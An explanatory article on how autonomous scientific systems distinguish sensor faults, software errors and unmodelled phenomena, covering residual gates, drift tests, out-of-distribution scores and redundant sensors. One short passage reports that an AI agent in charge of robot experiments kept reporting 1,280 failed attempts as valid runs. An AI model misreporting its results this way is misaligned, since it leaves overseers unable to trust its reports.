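# Sensor fault or new phenomenon: how autonomous scientific systems should treat data that contradict their physics

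## Why a measurement can disagree with its prediction

Autonomous scientific systems gather data and choose their next step without waiting for a person. Examples include telescopes that survey the sky on their own, planetary rovers, robotic underwater vehicles, and laboratories where robots make and test samples. Each system uses a model of what it studies to predict what its instruments will read. Readings that are very improbable under the model are an anomaly, whatever their cause. The instrument may have failed, the software may contain a mistake, or the model may leave out something that exists in the world. The right response depends on the cause, since a broken thermometer needs repair and a discovery needs further study.

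Suppose a robotic vehicle is surveying the deep sea floor. It uses its depth, its position and knowledge of the region to predict that the surrounding water will be at 4.0 °C, but its thermometer reads 6.0 °C. The 2.0 °C difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual.

A similar case occurred in February 1977, when a research ship towed ANGUS, a steel cage of cameras and sensors, through water at about 2 °C over the Galápagos Rift in the Pacific. Near midnight the temperature rose for three minutes and then fell back. Thirteen photographs from those minutes showed hundreds of live clams and mussels on lava that was bare before and after. Scientists dived to the spot in the submersible Alvin and found warm water, at 8 °C, flowing from cracks. It was the first known hydrothermal vent, according to *1977*, a history of the cruise by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution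 (WHOI). Earlier clues had been much weaker. According to WHOI's *The Trail of Discovery*, a 1976 expedition found a narrow zone only 0.2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea, and its camera photographed clamshells near a discarded beer can. Some scientists thought the shells were garbage from a ship.

### Two models behind every prediction

The vehicle's prediction of 4.0 °C comes from two models. The world model describes how the sea behaves, including how temperature changes with depth, how currents carry heat, and where the heat sources are. The observation model describes how the thermometer turns the state of the sea into a reading, including the expected scatter and the formula that converts voltage into degrees. Preston, Michel and colleagues (2022) used the underwater vehicle Sentry to map vent plumes in the Gulf of California. Their paper, *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal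 Environments for Expeditionary Science*, represents the two models as separate functions. One gives the probability of each next state of the world, and the other gives the probability of each reading in a given state.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes the path from world to reading as one formula:

$$y_t = D_t\big(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t\big)$$

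Here $x_t$ is the true quantity at time $t$, $h$ is the instrument's response to it, $b_t$ is the instrument's bias, and $n_t$ is random noise. $D_t$ stands for everything that happens to the value between the instrument and the software that finally uses it. If the response is perfect, the data path does not alter the value, and we ignore noise, a reading of 6.0 °C fits water at 6.0 °C with no bias exactly as well as water at 4.0 °C with a bias of 2.0 °C.

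Klymenko proves the general case. Each reading is a sum that includes the true quantity and the sensor's bias, so a jump of $a$ in either one, with the other behaving as before, gives the readings the same probability distribution. No test on those readings alone can tell the two cases apart better than chance. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the sensor, such as a second instrument's readings or a physical limit on how fast water can warm.

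The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics as a whole early in the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that nobody can regulate an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. A prediction therefore rests on a group of beliefs, some about the object and some about the apparatus, and a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the ailment from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Engineers can take the vehicle apart on deck, but at the bottom of the sea the vehicle has to infer what is wrong from its readings as a whole, as the doctor does.

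Scientists cannot know in advance from past cases which assumption behind a failed prediction is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an eighth planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares the two episodes to show that Duhem's problem arises in practice. The problem leaves several explanations possible but not necessarily equally likely, and Bayesian methods can weigh them against one another.

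### Four causes, and a change that looks like a discovery

A measurement can disagree with its prediction by chance, because readings scatter and a few land far from the expected value. If the vehicle's models allow a standard deviation of 1 °C, a residual of at least 2.0 °C in either direction turns up about once in 22 readings. If they allow only 0.1 °C, chance can be ruled out as the cause of a residual that large. Particle physicists ask for five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026), a review of how models in physics go wrong, describes two weaker results that did not survive further data. One was a 2003 claim to have found the pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, at 4.6 standard deviations, and the other was a 2015 excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider at 3.9.

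More data do not correct a fault in the instrument. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, but the cause was faulty equipment in its timing system. Similarly, in 2006 ocean temperature data seemed to show that the upper ocean had lost a great deal of heat since 2003. The data came from Argo floats, which are drifting robots that measure temperature as they rise, and from disposable probes dropped from ships. Satellites that track the Earth's energy balance showed no such loss. NASA's *Correcting Ocean Cooling* describes how the oceanographer Josh Willis found that some new floats read too cold and the older ship-launched probes read too warm. The cooling disappeared when both errors were corrected.

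Data transmission or analysis software can introduce errors even when the sensor is right. Klymenko separates values that a data link zeroes, repeats or loses from instrument failure because they need a different repair. Calculations can also be wrong. Scientists infer the depth of each ship-launched probe from the time since it hit the water and an assumed rate of fall, so a wrong rate would attach a correct temperature to the wrong depth. The survey vehicle's software could also miscalculate its depth. The prediction would then be wrong, while the water may really be at 6.0 °C, as the physics requires at the vehicle's true depth.

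The remaining cause is an unmodelled phenomenon, a real feature of the world that the world model omits, such as a hot spring under the vehicle. Dark energy entered cosmology this way. Two groups of astronomers expected cosmic expansion to be slowing and tried to measure by how much, but in 1998 they reported that it was accelerating. As Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount, the field considered dust, calibration and selection effects as explanations before it accepted the result. An omitted feature can also be mundane. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced that it had detected primordial gravitational waves, but the signal, though real, came from dust in our own galaxy.

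A harmless distribution shift (a change over time in the data a system receives) is easily mistaken for an unmodelled phenomenon. Suppose the vehicle moves to a shallower stretch where the water is 6.0 °C, as the world model predicts. The residual is zero, but a detector that only compares today's readings with those from the training period will raise the same alarm it would raise over a vent. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in monitors that use only a model's inputs. The paper's own monitor instead measures how easily a model can be made to contradict its predictions on new data while staying accurate on known examples. On 14 datasets it gave fewer false alarms over harmless shifts, although the proof that it works covers only severe shifts.

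*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it degrades the model's performance excessively compared with normal conditions. That definition is sensible for a product in service but risky for a survey, because one warm patch in a thousand kilometres of sea floor hardly changes the average error, yet it may be the most valuable find on the route.

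### Rare events and wrong models

The vehicle's designers know that its thermometer readings scatter, its calibration drifts over time and its chart is coarse. They can estimate each of these known unknowns and widen the range of readings that the vehicle treats as normal. Unknown unknowns are shortcomings that nobody has thought of, so no error bar includes them. Examples are the unmapped spring and a type of thermometer fault that the manufacturer has never seen.

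A known unknown becomes an unknown unknown when someone misjudges its size, as Cruz-Martinez and colleagues point out. The ocean-cooling episode comes close to this. In their retraction of the result, *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*, Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007) explain that the original study included a careful estimate of sampling error but no check for biases between types of instrument. The published uncertainty was sound for sampling error, but the biases were substantially larger.

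An anomaly can also lead people to confuse a rare event with a wrong model. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data, that is, when $P^\star \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, where $P^\star$ is the true process and $P_\theta$ is the model with its parameters set to $\theta$. If the whole region reads 6.0 °C, the vehicle's model may only need a higher deep-water temperature, in which case it had a bad setting but was not misspecified. If the 6.0 °C reading comes from a patch thirty metres wide and the model represents only broad, smooth layers, no setting will reproduce the patch, so the model is misspecified.

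A rare event is not, by itself, evidence against a model. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call a rare event that occurs at its predicted rate "a successful prediction". Their example is the merger of two black holes, which detectors record seldom, but about as often as theory predicts. Similarly, if the vehicle's world model predicts that a warm eddy will cross the track once in 1,000 hours, five eddies in 5,000 hours match the prediction. Forty would show that the model is wrong, even though each of them is possible under it. Events with unexpected properties, or in places where the model rules them out, also count against it. A rate takes many observations to establish, and a vehicle on its first pass has only one.

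A model can pass every available test and still have the wrong mechanism, because those tests only compare the data it generates with the measured data.

### Two errors and what they cost

A system can mishandle an anomaly by dismissing a real effect as a fault or by accepting a fault as a real effect. Two spacecraft each made one of these errors, and both crashed.

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander to the first error on 26 April 2023. As the craft approached its landing site on the Moon, it flew over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 km high, and the altimeter correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. To protect against a broken altimeter, a filter in the onboard software rejected altitudes too far from the software's own estimate, and from then on it rejected the true readings. ispace (2023) reports that the lander computed an altitude of zero while still about 5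 km up, descended slowly until its fuel ran out, and fell. The company had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

The European lander Schiaparelli made the opposite error over Mars on 19 October 2016. After its parachute opened, the craft spun faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor briefly stuck at its limit. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), the software treated this reading as correct and calculated a badly wrong orientation. Combined with later radar data, that orientation gave an altitude below ground. The computer released the parachute, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on equipment meant for use after landing. Schiaparelli was still 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h. BBC News'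 *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought it could still have landed safely with other checks in place. A test for impossible altitudes is an obvious candidate, but a roughly similar test caused the loss of Hakuto-R. Programming a machine to reject sensor readings more readily makes it less likely to accept false ones but more likely to discard correct ones.

How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on the machine. A survey telescope seldom damages itself by accepting or dismissing an anomaly. Itow, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report*, expect that coming sky surveys will have to distinguish rare flashes and possible signs of new physics from instrument and software artefacts. Accepting an artefact wastes observing time and may lead to a retraction. Dismissing a real flash can be worse, because it may fade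 before anyone reconsiders, and astronomers may never learn that they missed it.

A laboratory can usually make the sample again, so a dismissed discovery is easier to recover there. Accepting a false discovery does more harm, because the next experiments build on it. For a moving robot, either mistake can end the mission.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the most probable explanation can also be the wrong one to act on. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested this in simulation, with alarms that could come from worn equipment, weather or a deliberate attack. Acting on the most likely cause produced a loss of 8.80 on the study's scale, against 4.28 for passing every alarm to a human. At the moment of the alarm, the method labelled 58% of the attacks as a fault or as weather, and the response treated them as benign.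 Six hours later, it identified 73% of attacks correctly, up from 42%.

### What changes when the machine acts first

The crew over the Galápagos Rift had time to be unsure about the temperature spike. One of them noted its time and place, the film came up hours later, and the dive followed after that. The Argo floats act on almost nothing they measure, so their bad readings did them no harm, and Willis had another year of data by the time he changed his mind. Schiaparelli's computer calculated a false altitude and released the parachute without anyone checking the altitude first.

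Even when nothing crashes, acting before the disagreement is explained changes which data the system collects. If the survey vehicle dismisses the 6.0 °C reading as a glitch and holds its course, it never takes the second reading that would have exposed the mistake. Preston and colleagues warn that a robot too confident in a wrong model may plan a path that misses the phenomenon altogether. If the vehicle instead trusts a biased thermometer, it could keep circling a barren patch until its battery runs down.

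Some systems don't notice a contradiction because they never compare their results with an expectation. *Agon* (2026), an account of an autonomous research system, includes an experiment in which a robot running a trained control program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts. Every attempt was recorded as a normal completion. Videos from the system's robot experiments showed grippers closing on empty air, but the AI agent in charge kept reporting the runs as valid.

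## Detecting that data do not fit the model

To find a contradiction, the system needs a rule for when the residual, the difference between a reading and its prediction, is too large. The rule has to allow for the usual errors in both the prediction and the instrument.

### The residual test

Many robots apply such a rule inside a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the state of the world and of its own uncertainty. The filter predicts the next state from the world model, predicts the reading from the observation model, and subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. Engineers call this residual the innovation. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, and moves it further the more precise the sensor is relative to the prediction.

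Suppose the survey vehicle's prediction of water temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and its thermometer has one of 0.4 °C. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the residual should have a variance of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The 2.0 °C residual is then four standard deviations from zero, and its square in those units is 16. That figure is the normalized innovation squared. For several sensors at once the formula is

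$$\epsilon = z^\top S^{-1} z, \qquad S = H P H^\top + R$$

Here $z$ is the list of residuals, $P$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state, $H$ converts states into readings, and $R$ is the sensor noise. For the lone thermometer, $HPH^\top$ is 0.09 and $R$ is 0.16.

$S$ also includes how errors tend to occur together. Suppose the vehicle measures salinity as well, and an error in the chart usually pushes the temperature and salinity residuals the same way, with a correlation of 0.8. If both residuals are two standard deviations high, the statistic is 4.4, which is unremarkable for two sensors. If the temperature residual is two standard deviations high and the salinity residual is two low, the statistic is 40. Neither residual would stand out alone, but the combination is very improbable under the model.

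*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) sets out the conditions under which the statistic follows the chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals. Both models must be correct, the noise must follow a bell curve and be independent from one moment to the next, and the filter's uncertainties must match the true ones. With one degree of freedom, the statistic exceeds 10.828 by chance once in 1,000 readings (*Chi-Squared Critical Value Table*). Engineers call such a threshold a gate. This one corresponds to a residual of about 1.65 °C. The statistic for the vehicle's reading is 16, so the reading falls outside the gate.

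### False alarms and missed signals

If a vehicle takes 100,000 readings a day, about 100 of them will exceed 10.83 even when nothing is wrong, which is one false alarm about every 15 minutes. About 6 readings a day will reach 16 or more by chance, because a normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000 readings. One reading of 6.0 °C in a day's survey is therefore weak evidence of a sensor fault or a new phenomenon.

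Raising the gate to 16 would reduce the alarms from 100 to 6, but the vehicle would ignore any water less than 2.0 °C warmer than predicted. The 0.2 °C temperature anomaly from the 1976 Galápagos expedition would score only 0.16 on this vehicle's scale.

The duration of a misfit is more informative than its size. If successive errors are independent, two consecutive readings fall outside the 10.83 gate by chance about once in ten days. The 1977 temperature spike lasted three minutes, or about 200 consecutive readings at this sampling rate. Persistence rules out chance but not a sensor fault, since a stuck thermometer also produces a lasting misfit.

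These rates also depend on $S$ being right. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) notes that the test needs no outside measurement of the truth, because the filter already has every quantity in the formula, but that it relies on consistent estimates. If the true scatter is 1.0 °C and the designers wrote 0.5 °C, the 10.83 gate produces about 10,000 alarms a day instead of 100. If the true scatter is 0.5 °C and they wrote 1.0 °C, the 6.0 °C reading scores only 4, below the gate, and the vehicle continues past the vent.

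A gate that discards readings also biases later estimates of $S$. Many filters tune their noise settings on accepted readings, which exclude the largest residuals by design. For two sensors and a gate that accepts 95% of valid readings, Or calculates that the accepted readings average 1.685 on the statistic, compared with the textbook average of 2 for all readings. A filter tuned to an average of 2 will therefore underestimate the sensor noise, reduce $S$, and reject more valid readings.

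In Or's simulation of tracking a moving object, this tuning lowered the noise setting to 0.80 of its true value, and the share of accepted readings fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. Correcting for the known bias raised the setting to 1.04 of its true value and the share to 93.9%. The loss was small because the simulated filter had the right model. With a wrong model, the gate discards the readings that would correct the model, as Hakuto-R's software did with its altimeter's readings.

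An ordinary Kalman filter can recover from this. While it accepts no readings, its uncertainty grows, so $S$ grows until the disputed readings fall inside the gate. The filter then moves its estimate to match them. But unless the software logged the rejections, the anomaly drops out of the record unexplained.

### Slow drift

A thermometer that reads 0.25 °C too high stays well inside the gate. The bias raises daily alarms from 100 to about 270, but no single reading is enough to identify it. Averaging the statistic over many readings and dividing by the number of sensors can help detect it. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), the result should be close to 1. A higher value indicates a bias or a filter that underestimates its uncertainty, and a lower value indicates a filter that overestimates it.

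Averaging squared residuals detects a bias poorly because squaring discards the sign. Over 100 readings, the 0.25 °C bias raises the expected total from 100 to 125, but the 0.1% gate for 100 degrees of freedom is 149, so the biased readings will usually pass. The plain average of the same 100 residuals would be about 0.25 °C, five times its standard error of 0.05 °C.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the sign and runs continuously. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It updates a total after each reading:

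$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + u_t - k)$$

Here $u_t$ is the residual in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at each reading so that the total keeps returning to zero under ordinary scatter. An alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, and a second total detects negative drift. With $k = 0.25$ and $h = 18$, a standard approximation gives a little under one false alarm a day in each direction. A 0.25 °C bias adds about 0.25 to the total per reading, so the total reaches the limit after about 70 readings, or one minute.

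CUSUM fails if the prediction follows the faulty sensor. Suppose the filter corrects its temperature estimate by a tenth of each residual and the thermometer drifts by 0.001 °C per reading. The estimate trails the thermometer, and the residual settles at 0.01 °C, far too small to detect. After 1,000 readings, about a quarter of an hour, the thermometer is off by 1 °C. The test needs a prediction that does not depend on the thermometer, from a chart, a physical law or another sensor.

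### Scores learned from examples

The residual test does not carry over directly to images, because nobody can write down the expected value and uncertainty of every pixel in a rover's photograph. Engineers instead train a neural network on normal data and use it to score how much a new input differs from those data. Researchers often grade these out-of-distribution (OOD) scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

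**Distance in feature space.** A network that classifies images first converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. The detector uses the same formula as the residual test to measure how far a new image's features lie from the average for each known class, and outputs the smallest distance.

A distance score can fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish new data from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537. Similarly, a rover that has learned to sort rocks by colour could give a normal score to a rock with a familiar colour but an unfamiliar texture.

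Irrelevant features also make detection worse. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated a given set of strange images, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting these features required examples of the strange images, and the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

**Reconstruction error** is the difference between an input and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. It is used to detect anomalies because a network trained on normal data should rebuild strange data badly. The method can flag normal data and miss strange data, since an ordinary photograph of gravel is hard to compress, while a strange object with a smooth surface may be easy.

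Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that detectors of this type also need training data free of anomalies. If the vehicle's early dives crossed a vent that nobody noticed, the network may learn to reconstruct vent readings and fail to flag them.

**Density.** A generative model learns the distribution of normal data and can assign a probability density $p(x)$ to any new input, so inputs with low density are treated as strange. Such models sometimes assign higher density to strange images than to normal ones, even though this score seems the most principled of the three.

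One reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be unlike any typical sample from it. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density falls as the sum of the squared pixel values rises, and in images drawn from this distribution that sum is nearly always within 100 or so of 1,000. A dead camera that returns zero for every pixel has a sum of 0, so its output has about $e^{500}$ times the density of a typical image, and a density score would rate it the most normal image possible. A detector can look for sums that are too low as well as too high, but Li and colleagues note that different definitions of a typical input give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

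Density also depends on how the readings are expressed. Normal readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 all have equal density. Squaring them makes the smallest ones the densest, although the information is unchanged. In images, an incidental property can dominate the density. Cheng (2022), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Sciences*, mentions the number of active pixels, which can mislead a density model whatever the object in the picture.

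Li and colleagues attribute the problem to density scores leaving out how probable a reading is when something strange is happening. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and strange ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 have the same density under the normal model, so they get the same density score. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times more probable under the strange distribution than under the normal one, and a reading of −2 is about 400 times less probable. The ratio $p(x \mid \text{strange})/p(x \mid \text{normal})$ captures this difference, and it doesn't change with the units. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the ratio as a principled method, where others had presented it as a patch for density scores.

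Anomalies can also occur where normal data are densest. Stein, Seljak and Dai (2020), in *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation*, searched a million simulated particle collisions in which contest organisers had hidden an unknown particle. The particle accounted for 834 collisions (0.08%). None of these looked odd alone, and a plain density score picked out only ordinary outliers. The team instead compared the density at each collision's mass with the density expected from neighbouring masses, and found an excess near 3,750 GeV.

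After selecting the most anomalous collisions, Stein and colleagues estimated the particle's mass at 3,773 ± 8 GeV and the number of collisions that produced it at 1,000 ± 200. The count was right within its error, but the true mass was 3,823 GeV, 50 GeV above their estimate. They had also tried variables from an autoencoder but dropped them because they added more noise than the physical quantities did. The search worked because they expected a new particle to have a specific mass and the background to vary smoothly.

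### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers cannot be repaired, because a classifier learns only how its known classes differ from one another. The distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual. The other popular score, the classifier's confidence in its label, measures whether the input is hard to assign to a known class. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, which is what users want to know. For example, a classifier trained without dogs will confidently label a dog "cat" if the dog resembles a cat in every learned feature.

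Their tests of confidence scores support this. Across 14 image classifiers, a threshold that passed 95% of normal images also passed more than 60% of strange images on average. With the vehicle's 100,000 inputs, the same threshold would also raise 5,000 false alarms a day. Confidence scores also do badly on ambiguous normal images, with an AUROC against strange images of only about 0.6 when the normal set was photographs containing several objects. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a detector by its false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, which would expose a weakness like this before deployment.

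Li and colleagues then test the usual remedies:

- **An extra "anything else" class** helps only if the training examples resemble what turns up later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its "else" recognised bottles and cans as strange but not hamsters or mice.
- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers** improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of normal images.
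- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters** worked less well as normal data accumulated, because the uncertainty shrank.
- **Larger models** helped slowly. For the largest, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

Some of this evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The classifier in the last test was linear, so a more flexible one might separate images that it could not. The uncertainty experiment used a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough data will determine such a layer's output for every input. But data from one region need not determine what a flexible network does in another, so ensembles of such networks could keep disagreeing about strange inputs however much normal data they see. The case is strongest against classifiers, and the title of the conference version, Li,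 Lu and colleagues' *Position* (2025), mentions only supervised classifiers.

The ratio they prefer requires a probability for the data under the anomalous alternative, and nobody has written down that probability for an unmodelled phenomenon. Any fixed score will therefore miss some alternatives. A designer can choose which ones it detects by writing down the likely shapes of a sensor fault and a few physical effects and testing for those, as Stein and colleagues did for a particle with a definite mass. A general score can still help rank a telescope's million images so that the oddest get a second look, but it is much less suitable as the sole basis for declaring data normal.

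Part of the criticism does not apply to the residual test, because a world model predicts the reading itself and the vehicle needs to detect misfits in that reading. However, the test also misses whatever the model and sensors leave out. For example, if a cold seep changes the water's chemistry but not its temperature, a thermometer's residual stays at zero.

### Testing the model as a whole

The tests so far apply to one reading or a short run of readings. Physicists also test whether a model fits a whole body of data. In their review of misspecification, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe three kinds of check, all of which work on the vehicle's records after a dive.

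A goodness-of-fit test compares the distribution of the data with the distribution that the model generates. The vehicle's 100,000 residuals should form a bell curve 0.5 °C wide with about 100 values beyond the gate, so 2,000 beyond it would show that something is wrong. For data with many dimensions, analysts can train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data, and any success better than chance reveals a misfit. This method is sensitive, but even a trivial difference can produce high accuracy, so the accuracy does not measure how far apart the two distributions are. Other metrics do measure that distance, as how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, but calculating them takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The chi-squared test with correlations uses the same formula as the gate. According to the review, the test's covariance table is often hard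 to estimate and may itself cause the misfit.

Data splitting fits the model on one part of the data and tests it on another. A random split only shows whether the model memorised its examples. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting along physical lines, such as energy range or experiment. Cosmologists do this when they fit a model to light from the early universe, use it to predict today's expansion rate, and compare that with the rate measured from supernovae. The two values disagree, and researchers still debate whether the cause is new physics or a measurement error. An obvious split for ocean data is by type of instrument, which would have helped expose the biases behind the false report of ocean cooling.

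A closure test runs the whole analysis on synthetic data whose true answer is known. The vehicle's engineers could simulate a sea with one vent, pass it through the simulated thermometer and the real software, and check that the analysis recovers the vent. Simulating vents of many sizes would also show how large a vent must be before the software stops treating it as noise. The test depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the simulator and the software both use the same wrong fall rate for a ship-launched probe, the analysis will pass the test but give the wrong answer at sea.

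Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correct, since a wrong mechanism can produce the right data. They recommend a variety of tests but caution that the more checks an analyst runs, the more will fail by chance. Even with a perfect model, at least one of twenty independent checks at a 5% threshold will fail in 64% of cases.

### False alarms when conditions change

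A monitor that works well in the setting where engineers tuned it can raise false alarms in another. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) monitors a robotic crane using cameras, without access to the crane's own sensors. One network estimates hidden properties of the crane, such as motor strength, from its recent movements, and a second predicts its next position. AWARE raises an alarm if either the estimated properties or the prediction errors are too far from those in a reference set of normal runs.

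AWARE was tested on 240 real runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or its cable, and 120 had a weakened motor. The measure was average precision, on which a random signal scored 0.17 and a perfect detector would score 1. AWARE scored 0.93 with precise motion tracking, against 0.90 for the best rival, and 0.77 with ordinary cameras, against 0.61. Of the two signals, the estimated properties revealed moderate motor weakness, and the prediction errors were far better at revealing blows to the load.

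All the normal runs came from one crane in one setting. Beddow and colleagues acknowledge that new but normal conditions, such as different terrain for a mobile robot, may set off false alarms, but they did not measure how many. A survey vehicle crosses new terrain all day. They suggest updating the reference set periodically, but readings from a slowly drifting thermometer or a broad patch of warm water would then become part of the reference and stop raising alarms. They also suggest keeping separate references for the robot and its surroundings.

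AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases using ordinary cameras. It could do this because its training had varied the strength of each motor, which gave it a known list of causes to choose from. That list did not include a failed camera, and the team excluded runs in which a sensor was blocked or the load left the field of view. The results therefore do not show whether AWARE can distinguish a fault in the crane from a problem with the cameras.

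Most detectors do not list possible causes. Hodge and colleagues use one term, covariate shift, for any change in a system's inputs that leaves the correct interpretation of each input unchanged. Their examples include a camera that has begun to blur, software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, and more fog than the designers anticipated. The first two are faults that need repair and the third is a real weather condition, but all three can raise the same score.

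The vehicle's score of 16 is equally ambiguous, since a biased thermometer, a depth error or a vent could produce it. A hundred more readings at 16 would rule out chance but would not change the relative probabilities of those three explanations.

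## Tracing a misfit to a sensor or to the world

To tell a vent from a faulty thermometer, the vehicle has to compare the thermometer's readings with something else. Engineers call this fault detection and isolation. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means finding the part responsible.

### Three thermometers and one model

Suppose the vehicle carries three identical thermometers, A, B and C, side by side, and its model predicts 4.0 °C as before. This gives six comparisons, three between pairs of thermometers and three between a thermometer and the model. A comparison "breaks" when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

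| Cause | A–B | A–C | B–C | A–model | B–model | C–model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 2 °C high | breaks | breaks | holds | breaks | holds | holds |
| The water is 2 °C warmer | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| A, B and C all read 2 °C high | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| The software has the wrong depth | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks |
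| A and B both read 2 °C high | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | holds |
| The water is 2 °C warmer and C is stuck at 4.0 °C | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | holds |

If only A reads high, the three comparisons that include A fail and the other three hold, so the software can ignore A and rely on B and C. In warm water, the three thermometers match one another but not the model.

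A wrong depth leaves the same pattern as warm water, because it shifts the prediction for all three thermometers. A common-mode fault, in which one cause biases several sensors in the same way, also leaves this pattern. The cause could be a faulty calibration bath used for all three thermometers, or the vehicle's motors warming the water around them. Adding more identical thermometers would not expose the fault, because they would share it.

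The last two rows are also identical. A and B read 6.0 °C and C reads 4.0 °C, either because A and B share a fault or because the water is warm and C has stuck. A majority vote would accept 6.0 °C. That is sensible if thermometers fail independently, since one failure is then more likely than two, but much less sensible if A and B share a power supply.

Averaging helps detect a fault in one thermometer more than it helps detect a change in the water. With the earlier figures, the difference between two thermometers has a standard deviation of 0.57 °C for single readings and 0.14 °C for averages of 16. For the difference between a thermometer and the model, the standard deviation falls only from 0.5 °C to 0.32 °C, because averaging does not reduce the 0.3 °C uncertainty in the prediction. A 0.6 °C bias in A would usually push A–B and A–C past the 1-in-1,000 threshold, but not A–model. If the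 water were 0.6 °C warmer than predicted, usually none of the differences would exceed the threshold.

The table also assumes that the thermometers sit in the same water. A plume narrower than the gap between them could reach A and miss B and C, which would look like a fault in A. Mounting them closer together reduces that risk but makes it more likely that a single knock or heat source affects all three.

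Analytical redundancy means checking a sensor against a value computed from other sensors and known physics, and it can stand in for a spare instrument. With only two thermometers, A and B, on board, a disagreement between them does not show which is wrong, but if B matches the model and A does not, A is probably at fault. This rule can reject a working sensor when the model is wrong. If the model predicts water near 4 °C, but the water is warmer and A has stuck at 4.0 °C, the software rejects B even though B is correct.

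Measuring the speed of sound gives a better check. Near 4 °C, sound travels through sea water about 4 m/s faster for each extra degree, so the vehicle can calculate the temperature from the speed of sound, the pressure and the salinity. Water at 6.0 °C would carry sound about 8 m/s faster than the model predicts, whereas a bad calibration bath for the thermometers would not change the speed of sound. The check can therefore distinguish warm water from a fault that the thermometers share, but it can't distinguish a vent from a wrong depth, because the water really is at 6.0 °C in both cases.

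### Rain gauges that fail together

Weather networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Dust or debris can block a rain gauge so that it reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Without radar or satellite data, the only way to notice is to compare the gauge with its neighbours when it rains, but rain may fall at one station while another a few kilometres away stays dry.

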